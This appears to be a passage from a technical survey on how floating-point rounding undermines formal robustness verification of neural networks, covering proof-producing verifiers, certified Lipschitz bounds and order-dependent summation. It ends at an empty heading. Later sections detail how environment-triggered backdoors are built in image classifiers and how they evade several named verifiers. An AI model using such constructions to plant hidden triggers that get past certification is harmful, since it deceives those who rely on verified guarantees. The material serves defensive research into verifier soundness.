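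The same idea applies when a solver reports that no counterexample exists. Suppose some point in this part of the box had a margin of at most 0. Then 0.25 − x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both be at least 0, and so would their sum, 0.25 − 2x₁. But x₁ is at least 0.7, so the sum is at most −1.15. The multipliers on the two inequalities, here both 1, form a Farkas certificate. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory system of linear constraints has one.

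The multipliers don't need to be exact here either. Replacing the second one by 1.000001 changes −1.15 to −1.1499999, which still gives a contradiction. If the true margin is extremely small, approximate multipliers may fail to give one, in which case the verifier has to compute better multipliers or return "unknown".

### Marabou's proofs

Marabou is a complete verifier that combines the Simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, with case splits on ReLUs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but Marabou used to give no evidence when it reported that none existed. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to write a proof in these cases that a much simpler program can check.

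The proof is a tree with the same branches as the verifier's search. Each branching point splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases, and each leaf holds a Farkas certificate for the remaining linear problem. For the small classifier, one split on the second neuron is enough. The contradiction just derived is the certificate for the inactive leaf, and the active leaf's certificate uses only the lower bound on x₂, which keeps the margin at 0.15 or more.

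Marabou writes the network's weighted sums as equations whose right-hand sides are zero, and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. A leaf's certificate lists one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. The total must be zero for any real state of the network, so if its largest possible value within the bounds is negative, no real state satisfies the bounds. The checker uses the original equations, so errors that built up while Simplex rewrote them do not affect the check.

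Marabou also uses the ReLU to tighten bounds during the search, and a linear combination alone cannot justify these steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the proof records them as lemmas. For example, a Farkas certificate may show that a neuron's output is at most 5, and a separate rule then concludes that its input is also at most 5.

Producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Isac and colleagues report that proof production succeeded in almost all cases and that checking the proofs was usually much faster than the original verification.

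Proof size is a bigger obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing it may take a lot of memory even for small networks. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production also works with only some of the verifier's features.

### Checking the proofs exactly

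*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's own checker, a C++ program, calculates in floating point. The checker could in principle accept a false proof if rounding turned a total of zero into a small negative number.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a checker that uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same system. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the verification problem has no solution. The proof, by induction on the tree, shows that a valid certificate at a leaf rules out that case and that the two sides of every split together cover all possibilities.

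They tested the checker on two sets of problems with small networks. The times are averages per problem.

| Problems | ReLUs in the network | Proofs checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The exact check took nearly five times as long as the search that produced the proof, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ check. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowdown comes partly from exact arithmetic and partly from their use of simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. They did not measure the two effects separately.

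Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, so the test found no case where rounding in the C++ checker mattered. This is weak evidence about harder problems, where rounding is more likely to matter, because the test left out 50 proofs of 5 MB or more and ran with Marabou's ReLU lemmas switched off. Marabou relies on these lemmas to handle larger problems. The Imandra checker can process them, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved that part of the checker sound.

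### A verified Lipschitz certifier

A Lipschitz certifier is small enough that its developers can prove the program correct instead of checking a proof for every answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, using Dafny, a language whose compiler checks programs against a written specification. Dafny compiles real numbers to exact fractions.

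They first found three faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, only one of which comes from rounding. With weights of about 10^-38, the certifier's float32 arithmetic gave a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it declared every input robust at every radius.

The other two faults would remain in exact arithmetic. A coding error made the certifier accept any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. The third fault was in the routine that estimates each layer's norm. It added 10^-9 to a vector's length to avoid dividing by zero, which made its estimates too small for layers with small weights. For a layer with a single weight of 10^-5, it returned about 9.4 × 10^-6.

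To exploit this fault, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The certifier then classed 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of those images.

Their own certifier rules out all three faults, provided that Dafny is correct and the few standard mathematical facts they assumed are true. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. After computing the Lipschitz constants once, it takes about 8 milliseconds per input.

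The theorem does not cover the network's rounding, which Murray's counterexamples exploit. The specification takes a list of scores and covers every input whose exact scores equal that list. In use, the scores come from a program that rounds, so the specification often does not cover even the input being certified.

### Bounding a norm from above

The Lipschitz constant depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and even a program that uses exact arithmetic generally cannot calculate a spectral norm in finitely many steps. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the vector. The matrix stretches no vector by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the program stops early, the computed Lipschitz constant is too small and the certificates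 may be false.

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It relies on two facts about a matrix M:

- the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M;
- the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The method replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result, for n steps in total. It then computes the Frobenius norm and takes the square root n times, which always gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M. The bound tightens quickly as n grows because the Frobenius norm of a matrix with r rows exceeds its spectral norm by at most a factor of √r, and the n square roots shrink this factor to r^(1/2^(n+1)).

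In the small classifier, the true norm of the first weight matrix is √2, or about 1.4142, and the true Lipschitz constant is 2. For each bound on that norm, the table lists the largest certified radius, which is the margin of 0.75 at (1, 0.5) divided by the product of the bound and √2 for the output layer.

| Gram steps | Bound on the first matrix's norm | Lipschitz constant | Largest certified radius |
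|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0000 | 2.828 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 1.6818 | 2.378 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 1.4768 | 2.089 | 0.359 |
| 12 | 1.4143 | 2.0002 | 0.37497 |

The early steps matter much more in deep networks. Murray found that the plain Frobenius norm and a similar simple formula overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 in the networks he tested. These errors multiply across the layers to a factor of 10^4 to 10^10, so the certifier would accept nothing.

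With fractions, each step roughly doubles the number of digits in every entry, so 12 steps would make the entries thousands of times longer. Tobler and colleagues avoid this by dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm and truncating the entries to 16 decimal places. They then bound the norm of the discarded part and add this bound to the result. For square roots, which fractions often cannot represent, they use Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x.

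The exact-rational certifier therefore also approximates, but always in the safe direction. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier.

### Fractions or float64

Tobler and colleagues' program took 17 minutes to compute the norms for the MNIST network and just over 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray attributes the long time to the CIFAR-10 input layer, which has 3,072 columns. Each step after the first multiplies two 3,072 × 3,072 matrices, which takes about 14 billion multiplications of fractions even when the program uses the symmetry of the result.

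His version does these multiplications in float64 and tracks the error. Each step works as follows.

1. Compute AᵀA in float64 and check that every entry is finite. If A has p rows, the Frobenius norm of the error is at most γₚ times the square of A's Frobenius norm, plus a tiny underflow term.
2. Divide the result by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, using fractions, and round the entries back to float64. Bound the size of this rounding error.
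3. Save both errors and add them to the bound when undoing the divisions and taking the square roots at the end.

The Frobenius norms also come from float64 sums, with an allowance for rounding. Because these sums have millions of terms, the exact γₙ would be a fraction with tens of millions of digits, so Murray uses the simpler nu/(1 − nu) after checking that nu is small enough for it to be valid. He proved in Rocq that the final result is never below the true norm.

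Computing all the CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds, and the results matched the exact-rational ones to within a relative error of 3.5 × 10^-11 for every layer. Float64 accounts for only part of the speed-up. Murray also works with MMᵀ when it is smaller than MᵀM, since a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm. The CIFAR-10 input layer has 512 rows, so its matrices shrink from 3,072 × 3,072 to 512 × 512. Murray says this cut the time for that layer from minutes to seconds.

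The exact-rational program could use the same shortcut, which needs about 140 times fewer multiplications for 12 steps on the input layer. Tobler and colleagues' times imply a speed of about 2.4 million multiplications per second for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that speed, the norms would take roughly ten minutes. Fractions would then be practical for a network of this size, but the number of multiplications grows with the cube of the layer width, so they would soon become too slow for wider networks.

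A float64 calculation with a proven error bound is as sound as one in exact fractions, and on these networks the extra accuracy of fractions has no practical benefit. The difference of 3.5 × 10^-11 is negligible next to the float32 rounding allowance on CIFAR-10, which is about as large as the whole L·ε term.

Fractions are more useful for short calculations, such as the final comparison with zero, where they take little computation and simplify the proof of correctness. They also help when nobody has derived an error bound for the floating-point version, or when the bound is too wide to give an answer. For example, exact arithmetic can determine whether the switch in Zombori and colleagues' backdoor is on, but outward rounding in float64 cannot.

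## Can a verifier reason about the floating-point program itself?

An exact verifier avoids rounding in its own calculation, but the deployed program still rounds. IEEE 754 specifies the exact result of every addition and multiplication, so a verifier can in principle treat rounding as part of the program and prove what the program computes without needing an error margin. Software verifiers, which engineers use to find bugs in C code or prove there are none, already work this way, but on neural networks they are slow and sometimes wrong. Some researchers have therefore approximated the rounding inside a solver or removed floating point from the deployed network.

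### From C code to a formula

The user first translates the network into C and adds an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-line example using the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, its output never falls as x grows. The assertion requires the same for any two float32 inputs, but it fails for 15 and 15 + 3 × 2^-20 (about 15.0000029).

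For 15 the program returns exactly 15/16 = 0.9375. For the larger input, adding 1 gives 16 + 3 × 2^-20. Float32 numbers just above 16 are 2^-19 apart, so this sum lies halfway between two of them and rounds up to 16 + 2^-18. The denominator is therefore slightly too large, and the quotient rounds to 0.9375 − 2^-24. The exact function rises by about 10^-8 between the two inputs, while the program's output falls by about 6 × 10^-8.

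Even a dip this small can invalidate a proof. Bound propagation usually evaluates an increasing activation only at the two ends of a neuron's range. If it does so here with rounding to nearest, it computes an upper bound of 0.9375 − 2^-24 on the output, but the program returns 0.9375 at the lower end.

A bounded model checker, one common kind of software verifier, unrolls the program's loops and treats every bit of every variable as an unknown. It then builds a logical formula that is true when the program runs correctly and the assertion fails. Any bits a solver finds that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If no such bits exist, the assertion always holds.

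The formula for a single multiplication is already long. In the number system with three significant bits, take 1.25 × 1.5, whose significands are 101 and 110 in binary. The formula contains nine one-bit products, one for each pair of bits, and a grid of one-bit adders that combines them into the six-bit result 011110. It also has to describe the rounding. Since the top bit is 0, the program keeps the next three bits, 111, and drops 10. It rounds up if the first dropped bit is 1 and either another dropped bit or the last kept bit is also 1. Here the first dropped bit and the last kept bit are both 1, so 111 becomes 1000, the exponent goes up by one, and the result is 2 instead of 1.875. The formula also handles signs, subnormals, infinities and NaN.

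Multiplying two 24-bit float32 significands takes 576 one-bit products and about 550 adders. Solvers usually take their input as clauses, each requiring at least one of a few bits to have a given value. A straightforward translation of one multiplication needs over 9,000 clauses, not counting rounding. If one factor is a fixed weight, about half of its bits are known to be 0, which reduces the count to roughly 4,000. A fully connected network with 170,000 weights would still need hundreds of millions of clauses for its multiplications alone. Additions also take many clauses, because the program must first line up the two numbers by shifting one of them, and the distance depends on both exponents.

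The program is hard to verify because of rounding as well as its length. In real arithmetic, a ReLU network is linear once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on, so one linear program covers every input with that pattern. Rounding breaks each linear piece into a huge number of tiny steps. The solver also can't simplify the formula by reordering sums or cancelling terms, because those changes can alter the result. According to Manino and colleagues, software verifiers in earlier tests could not prove two matrix multiplication programs equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

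### Eight verifiers on neural network code

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well these tools perform. It contains 912 C programs, each with one assertion. Of these, 201 check a single mathematical function, activation or small layer, and the other 711 check whole networks with up to about 170,000 parameters. The assertion holds in 450 programs and fails in 462, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

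The correct answers come from several sources. For mathematical functions and networks with one input, Manino and colleagues ran the code on every relevant float32 value. They constructed other problems so that the answer was known in advance, for example by turning a logical formula into a ReLU network whose assertion fails exactly when the formula has a solution.

Some of the "safe" labels are less certain because rounding could in principle make a few of them wrong. The "safe" labels for 125 programs translated from a competition for neural network verifiers come from tools that assume real arithmetic. Another 54 rely on a Lipschitz bound proven for the real-arithmetic network.

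Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

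On average, a verifier answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% wrongly. PeSCo's ten errors are the most serious, because each time it reported a false claim as proved. A false alarm is easier to catch if the tool provides an input, since the user can run the program on it.

Many of CBMC's false alarms come from C library functions such as the exponential. CBMC has no code for most of them, so it assumes they can return any number, sometimes within a plausible range. Manino and colleagues therefore added C code for these functions from MUSL, an open-source library, and ran the tests again. CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45, and 27 of those were false proofs. The number of correct answers changed little for CBMC and Pinaka, falling by 17 for CBMC and rising by eight for Pinaka.

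The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers, which have at most ten inputs, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. ESBMC, the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers, solved 16 of the 108 problems about Lipschitz-bounded networks, and ten of those were on networks with layers only four neurons wide. It solved six of the 96 problems about networks with one input, although these can be solved without symbolic reasoning by testing every possible input. Manino and colleagues ran all of the roughly two billion float32 numbers in the input range, −2 to 3. Exhaustive testing is infeasible with two inputs, which have about four billion billion combinations.

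Everyone who wrote the benchmark also helps to develop ESBMC, though they ran it unchanged. They also report results for successive versions. The 2023 version gave 436 correct answers and 295 wrong ones, 210 of which were false proofs. The cause was a programming error in an algorithm unrelated to rounding, and nobody noticed it until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers, the 2025 version gave ten, and the 2026 version gave none but solved only 114 problems. So a verifier that models every bit can still be unsound if its own code has bugs.

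Even a correct proof covers only the C program as the verifier interprets it. The C99 standard lets each implementation determine the accuracy of floating-point operations, and the same network run in PyTorch may use different operations.

### Rounding as constraints in a mixed-integer program

A verifier can cover the floating-point program without modeling individual bits by giving each rounded result a range. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a tool that does this. It replaces the floating-point network with one that computes on intervals of real numbers wide enough to contain the rounding errors, then encodes the new network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program.

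The bound γₙ shows why such constraints can stay linear. If a neuron's inputs zᵢ are pixel values or ReLU outputs, they are never negative, so its computed sum ŝ (before the bias) satisfies

Σ wᵢzᵢ − γₙ Σ |wᵢ|zᵢ ≤ ŝ ≤ Σ wᵢzᵢ + γₙ Σ |wᵢ|zᵢ,

leaving underflow aside. Both ends are linear in the zᵢ. The rounding therefore adds constraints but no new variables that must be 0 or 1, apart from those for neurons that the wider ranges make unstable.

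For the two-input classifier that adds and subtracts 2^24, this kind of constraint lets each hidden value be off by about 1. The smallest margin in the box with ε = 0.3 then drops from 0.15 to about −1.85, so the verifier does not issue the false certificate. However, the verifier is no longer complete with respect to the program. The constraints allow combinations of rounding errors that no actual run produces, so a reported counterexample can be spurious.

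The solver's own arithmetic remains a problem, since Gurobi's default tolerance of 10^-6 is larger than a float32 rounding error near 1, which is at most 6 × 10^-8.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than established complete methods such as MIPVerify. Murray counts it among the few tools that do not assume real arithmetic. To his knowledge, though, ERAN is the only public floating-point-sound verifier demonstrated on networks as large as his, so FMIPVerify is either not public or has been demonstrated only on smaller networks.

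### Networks without floating point

Developers can also remove floating-point arithmetic from the network. A fixed-point number is an integer that stands for a multiple of 2^-F, where F is the number of fractional bits. Adding two such numbers with the same F is an integer addition, which is exact unless it overflows. Multiplying them gives a product with 2F fractional bits, so the program shifts it right by F bits and discards the lowest F bits.

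Integer addition is exact, so its order does not matter, and one proof can cover any processor that follows the same rules for shifting and overflow. However, the rounding is usually much coarser than in float32, so a proof about the real-arithmetic network is weak evidence about the fixed-point program. Suppose the two-input classifier runs with F = 2, so that every number is a multiple of 0.25, and rounds its inputs down. At (0.9, 0.2) the real-arithmetic network outputs A with a margin of 0.15. The fixed-point program rounds the input to (0.75, 0), computes 0.75 for A and 1 for B, and outputs B. This example is small enough that a verifier could try all 16 rounded inputs that the box allows.

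Early tools for larger networks used bit-vector solvers, which reason about integers bit by bit. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, found that these scale poorly and used a mixed-integer program instead. Such programs have no shift operation, but whole-number variables can describe one exactly. If v is an integer and y is the result of shifting it right by F bits, then

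2^F·y ≤ v ≤ 2^F·y + 2^F − 1,

and only one whole number y satisfies this. With F = 4 and v = 53, for example, y must be 3.

Mistry and colleagues tested their encoding with Gurobi on several MNIST networks and three other benchmarks. On most benchmarks it solved significantly more problems than the bit-vector tools, and where both succeeded, it was usually about ten times faster. Gurobi's tolerances matter less here than in the floating-point case because the permitted values are whole numbers apart, but they still matter. If a neuron adds 784 values, each off by 10^-5 and multiplied by a weight of 127, the total error is almost 1.

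Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, later added bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples, and report better scalability than previous tools on image networks quantized with PyTorch. However, the 2020 technical report on scalable verification of quantized networks proved that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe this makes it harder in the worst case than verifying a real-arithmetic ReLU network, which is NP-complete.

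A verifier can avoid the bit-exact problem if the fixed-point program has a proven error bound. In the two-input classifier, the weights are 1 and −1 and the bias is a multiple of 0.25, so only the inputs round. Rounding them down lowers the margin by less than 2 × 2^-F. With F = 4, this bound is 0.125, less than the smallest real-arithmetic margin of 0.15, so the existing proof also holds for the fixed-point program. Two integer bits and a sign bit are enough to prevent overflow. For a larger network, a mixed-integer program can choose the number of bits for each variable so that the total error stays below a given limit. But that limit must be smaller than the margins in the real-arithmetic proof, which may require more bits than the hardware offers.

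Removing floating point also restricts what the network can compute. ReLU needs only a comparison, but functions such as the exponential need approximations or tables, as in the integer-only version of randomized smoothing. Sensor readings often arrive in floating point, so a complete proof must also cover their conversion to integers.

### Keeping the original network's answers

Many networks described as 8-bit still do part of the calculation in floating point. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) analyses a scheme in which the weights and activations are small integers, but the program adds up each neuron's products and bias in floating point. The paper's method checks whether the quantized network gives the same class as the original network, not whether it is robust.

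In one of their examples, a neuron computes 0.9x₁ − 0.63, plus a term for a second input that is 0 here. At x₁ = 0.7 the neuron's value is 0, so the first class loses to the other, which has a constant score of 0.01. A 4-bit version stores values as multiples of 1/15, so 0.9 becomes 14/15 and 0.7 becomes 11/15. The neuron's value is then about 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, and the first class wins.

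Inputs that a quantized network classifies differently from the original lie close to the quantized network's decision boundary, where its confidence is low. Before deployment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's algorithm, CoMPAQt, computes an upper bound on the quantized network's confidence over all possible inputs of this kind. At run time, if the network's confidence on an input is above the bound, its class must match the original's. Otherwise the program tries a network with more bits.

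CoMPAQt computes the bound with a mixed-integer program. An 8-bit ReLU has up to 256 linear pieces, far too many to encode separately for every neuron. CoMPAQt therefore uses two binary variables to mark the ends of the neuron's range and encloses the steps between those ends in a parallelogram. This approximation can make the bound too high, but the only effect is that more inputs go to the larger networks.

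On MNIST, two tabular data sets and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, this method guaranteed the original network's class on every input while reducing computation by an average factor of 3.8. Ordinary quantization reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4 but changed some answers, and in a simulated ACAS Xu flight it produced a path up to 65.83 miles from the original network's. For devices that can't store the larger networks, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested a group of low-precision networks that warns the user when it can't confirm an answer. It matched the original on 99.994% of test inputs and reduced computation by a factor of 4.1.

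Like most of the certificates discussed so far, this guarantee does not account for floating-point rounding error. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the original a floating-point network but define its weights and activations as real numbers, and they treat the quantized network's floating-point sums as exact. They therefore prove agreement only between two idealised networks. When the original's two highest scores are nearly equal, its float32 program may still give a different class. Covering that case would require bounding both programs' rounding errors.

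## What if the deployed network adds in a different order or precision?

A proof about one floating-point program does not apply to another program that runs the same weights. Jia and Rinard attacked five PyTorch convolution methods, each of which is a different program. Even a single method can add its terms in a different order on another graphics card, or on the same card when it processes more images at once. Szász and colleagues built networks that classify normally in one environment and get nearly everything wrong in another, and every verifier they tested certified some of them.

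### Why the same weights give different results

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, the sum of the diagonal of AᵀA, where A is a 100 × 100 matrix with every entry equal to 0.01. The sum should be 1, but an Nvidia A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905, because the software uses a different multiplication routine on each card and the routines group the terms differently. Float32 cannot store 0.01 exactly, and the exact sum for the stored values is about 0.99999996. The A100's result is correctly rounded, and the H100's is off by about 9 × 10^-7. Each product goes through at most 199 rounded operations, so the standard bound allows an error of 1.2 × 10^-5, which covers both cards.

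The order can also change between runs on the same machine. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues traced such changes to auto-tuning, in which the software times several routines just before running the network and uses the fastest.

The deployed network can also differ in ways other than order. For example, it may use a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. In the number system with three significant bits, 1.25 × 1.5 − 1.75 gives 0.125 with a fused multiply-add but 0.25 with separate instructions, because the product 1.875 rounds to 2 before the subtraction. A compiler may also merge two layers into one by multiplying their weights in advance. If one layer multiplies by 1.5 and the next by 1.25, the merged weight is 1.875, which is stored as 2. For an input of 3, the merged layer gives 6, while the separate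 layers give 5, because 4.5 rounds to 4 and 4 × 1.25 = 5.

The Winograd method changes the sums themselves. For a filter with weights g₀, g₁, g₂ and inputs d₀, d₁, d₂, the direct method computes d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. The Winograd method computes the same number as

(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

The Winograd method saves time by reusing the last two of its three products for the neighbouring output. Suppose the filter is (1, 0, 1) and the inputs are (1, 2^24, 1). The direct method returns 2 because the large input has weight 0. The Winograd method adds the large input and then subtracts it. In float32 its three products are 0, 2^24 and −(2^24 − 1), so it returns 1. The error is 1, but the bound γₙ for the direct sum allows an error of only 4 × 10^-7.

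The deployed network may also use a different number format. Many programs store weights in float16 or bfloat16 and do part of the arithmetic in float32. Bfloat16 has the range of float32 but only 8 significant bits.

Finally, some software flushes subnormal numbers to zero. Murray ran single multiplications and additions through TensorFlow and compared the results with correctly rounded ones. The float16 results matched. In float32 and float64, TensorFlow replaced subnormal results with 0, treated subnormal operands as 0, and offered no supported way to turn this off. The effect is usually tiny, but a network can magnify it. In float32, for example, 1.5 × 2^-126 − 2^-126 is the subnormal number 2^-127, which flushing replaces with 0. If the next layer multiplies by 2^127, the result is 1 without flushing and 0 with it.

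### How far apart the outputs are

Without an attacker, the differences are usually too small to matter. Möller and colleagues say that they rarely change the predicted class. The image classifier ResNet-18 gave bit-for-bit identical results on an A100 and on a virtual partition of an A100, although the partition did change the results of other networks.

Large language models perform many more operations per answer, so the differences have more chances to accumulate. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model and prompt produce different output scores on different systems, and uses these deviations to identify the system. Of 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models, *Ekka* (2026) attributes about 19.4% purely to numerical precision, such as accumulating sums in bfloat16. That figure does not measure how often an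 answer changes.

A numerical difference matters in a classifier only if it is large enough, relative to the margin, to change the leading class. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes this point about medical images.

### Verifying a deployed network

Szász and colleagues define the problem in terms of an environment E, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. They write f(x; θ) for the exact function with weights θ, and r(x; θ, E) for the set of outputs that the deployed program can produce at x. If the environment is deterministic, the set has one member. Suppose that the network's outputs are the margins of the correct class over the others. The verifier then has to prove that

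z ≥ 0 for every representable input x in the region and every z in r(x; θ, E).

The definition ignores how likely each output is, so an order of addition that occurs once in a billion runs counts as much as the usual one. It also covers only inputs that the format can represent. A network may satisfy this condition but fail the real-arithmetic one, for instance if every counterexample either lies between representable inputs or has a tiny negative margin that rounds to 0.

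Completeness is easy to achieve, since a program that attacks the deployed network and reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample never rejects a robust input. Such a program is not sound, though, and Szász and colleagues examine soundness.

### Why following one order is not enough

Their proofs use the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers. Outward-rounded intervals contain the exact sum and the result of any program that adds in the verifier's order. They can miss the result of a program that adds in another order, even with only three terms. The table shows 1, 1 and 2^24 = 16,777,216 added in float32.

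| Order | Program's result | Outward-rounded interval |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^24 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 to 16,777,218 |
| (2^24 + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 to 16,777,220 |

Every step in the top row is exact, so directed rounding doesn't widen the interval, which is a single point. The interval excludes the result of the program in the bottom row, which loses each 1 to rounding. Miné's error terms would widen the interval enough to include that result, but they would not be enough in the earlier case with nine ones.

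A verifier could instead compute its lower bound in the order that gives the smallest result, which would make the bound valid for every order. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always give that order. The interval computed in sorted order can also miss the result of another order. For example, when 2^24 − 1, 5 and 2 are added from largest to smallest, every step is exact and the interval is the single point 16,777,222. A program that adds the 2 before the 5 rounds twice and returns 16,777,220.

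Trying every order is infeasible for long sums. Three numbers have three essentially different orders of addition, ten have over 34 million, and a first-layer neuron on MNIST adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest or largest possible result is NP-hard, but do not prove it. Their evidence is a theorem by Kao and Wang about a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error when the numbers have mixed signs. A verifier doesn't need the exact extremes, because its proofs remain sound with a looser bound that is quick to compute.

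### Networks that respond to their environment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a backdoor to the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had attacked. Whether the new backdoor activates does not depend on the image. An extra filter with zero weights and a bias of 1 supplies a constant input to a neuron, which sums a list of weights. The sum depends on the order or precision of the additions, and it controls the same digit-shifting switch as in the earlier backdoor. In the table, ω is the value at which the spacing between a format's numbers becomes 2, which is 2^24 in float32 and 2^53 in float64.

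| Network | Terms, in order | Left-to-right result | Exact result | Result that triggers the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | 0 in ω's own format, 1 in higher precision | 1 | 0 or 1, by design |
| Order1 | Four of ω/4, then 1, then four of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 15 | Anything but 0 |
| Order2 | 512 of 2/512, then ω, −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω, −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 |

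The network built to misbehave in float32 classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in float64 and 0.11% in float32. The accuracies were reversed for the network built to misbehave in float64.

Szász and colleagues ran the order networks in eight environments: PyTorch and Flux (a machine-learning library for the Julia language), each on a processor and a graphics card, with batches of 1 and 10 images. Order1 misbehaved in five of them. With PyTorch on the graphics card, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of 10. Order2 misbehaved only in Flux on the graphics card with single images. Order3 never misbehaved, because its backdoor needs an order that adds ω almost at the start.

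Eight verifiers then checked the networks on 100 test images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. A verifier that accounted for every possible execution would certify none of the images. Every verifier missed the backdoors in the precision network and in Order3, and typically certified 94 to 97 images, as many as for the classifier without a backdoor. All eight rejected every image for Order1. For Order2, only DeepZ, DeepPoly and the two tools built on them, RefineZono and RefinePoly, did so. The other four, MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, missed the backdoor.

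The successes are weaker evidence of soundness for the deployed network than they seem. The exact sum in Order1 is 15, which triggers the backdoor, so a verifier that is sound only for the real-arithmetic network would still reject it. MIPVerify and MN-BaB also happened to add in an order that triggered the backdoor when they ran the network, so clean images already looked misclassified. DeepZ and DeepPoly probably rejected Order2 because of Miné's error terms. In float64, each addition that involves 2^53 widens the interval by at least 2, which is enough to stretch an exact value of 2 down to 0, but not a value of 512.

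Szász and colleagues also ran β-CROWN in float32 on the precision network that misbehaves in float64. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, the same as in float64, so the backdoor is also active in real arithmetic. β-CROWN's certificates were therefore false even for the real-arithmetic network. Outward-rounded float32 intervals would have prevented this because they place the sum between 0 and 2.

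Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the huge weights make these backdoors easy to spot. They suggest spreading the weights over several layers, or having the backdoor respond to a pixel as well as to the environment.

Möller and colleagues choose an image and slightly retrain an ordinary classifier, without introducing huge weights, until its two highest scores for that image are almost equal. Then they try 256 variants at a time until two graphics cards give the image different classes. Half of the variants reorder the terms inside a matrix product, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic, and half have five flipped bits in the weights. With five types of Nvidia card and three image classifiers, they report success rates above 90%, both in float32 and in lower precision. The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

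This attack works against someone who tests the network on one card and deploys it on another. It is unlikely to work against a verifier, because an image whose top two classes almost tie will usually have a differently classified neighbour within any ordinary radius, so the verifier would not certify it. The networks by Szász and colleagues, by contrast, receive false certificates for ordinary test images.

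### Bounds that hold for every order

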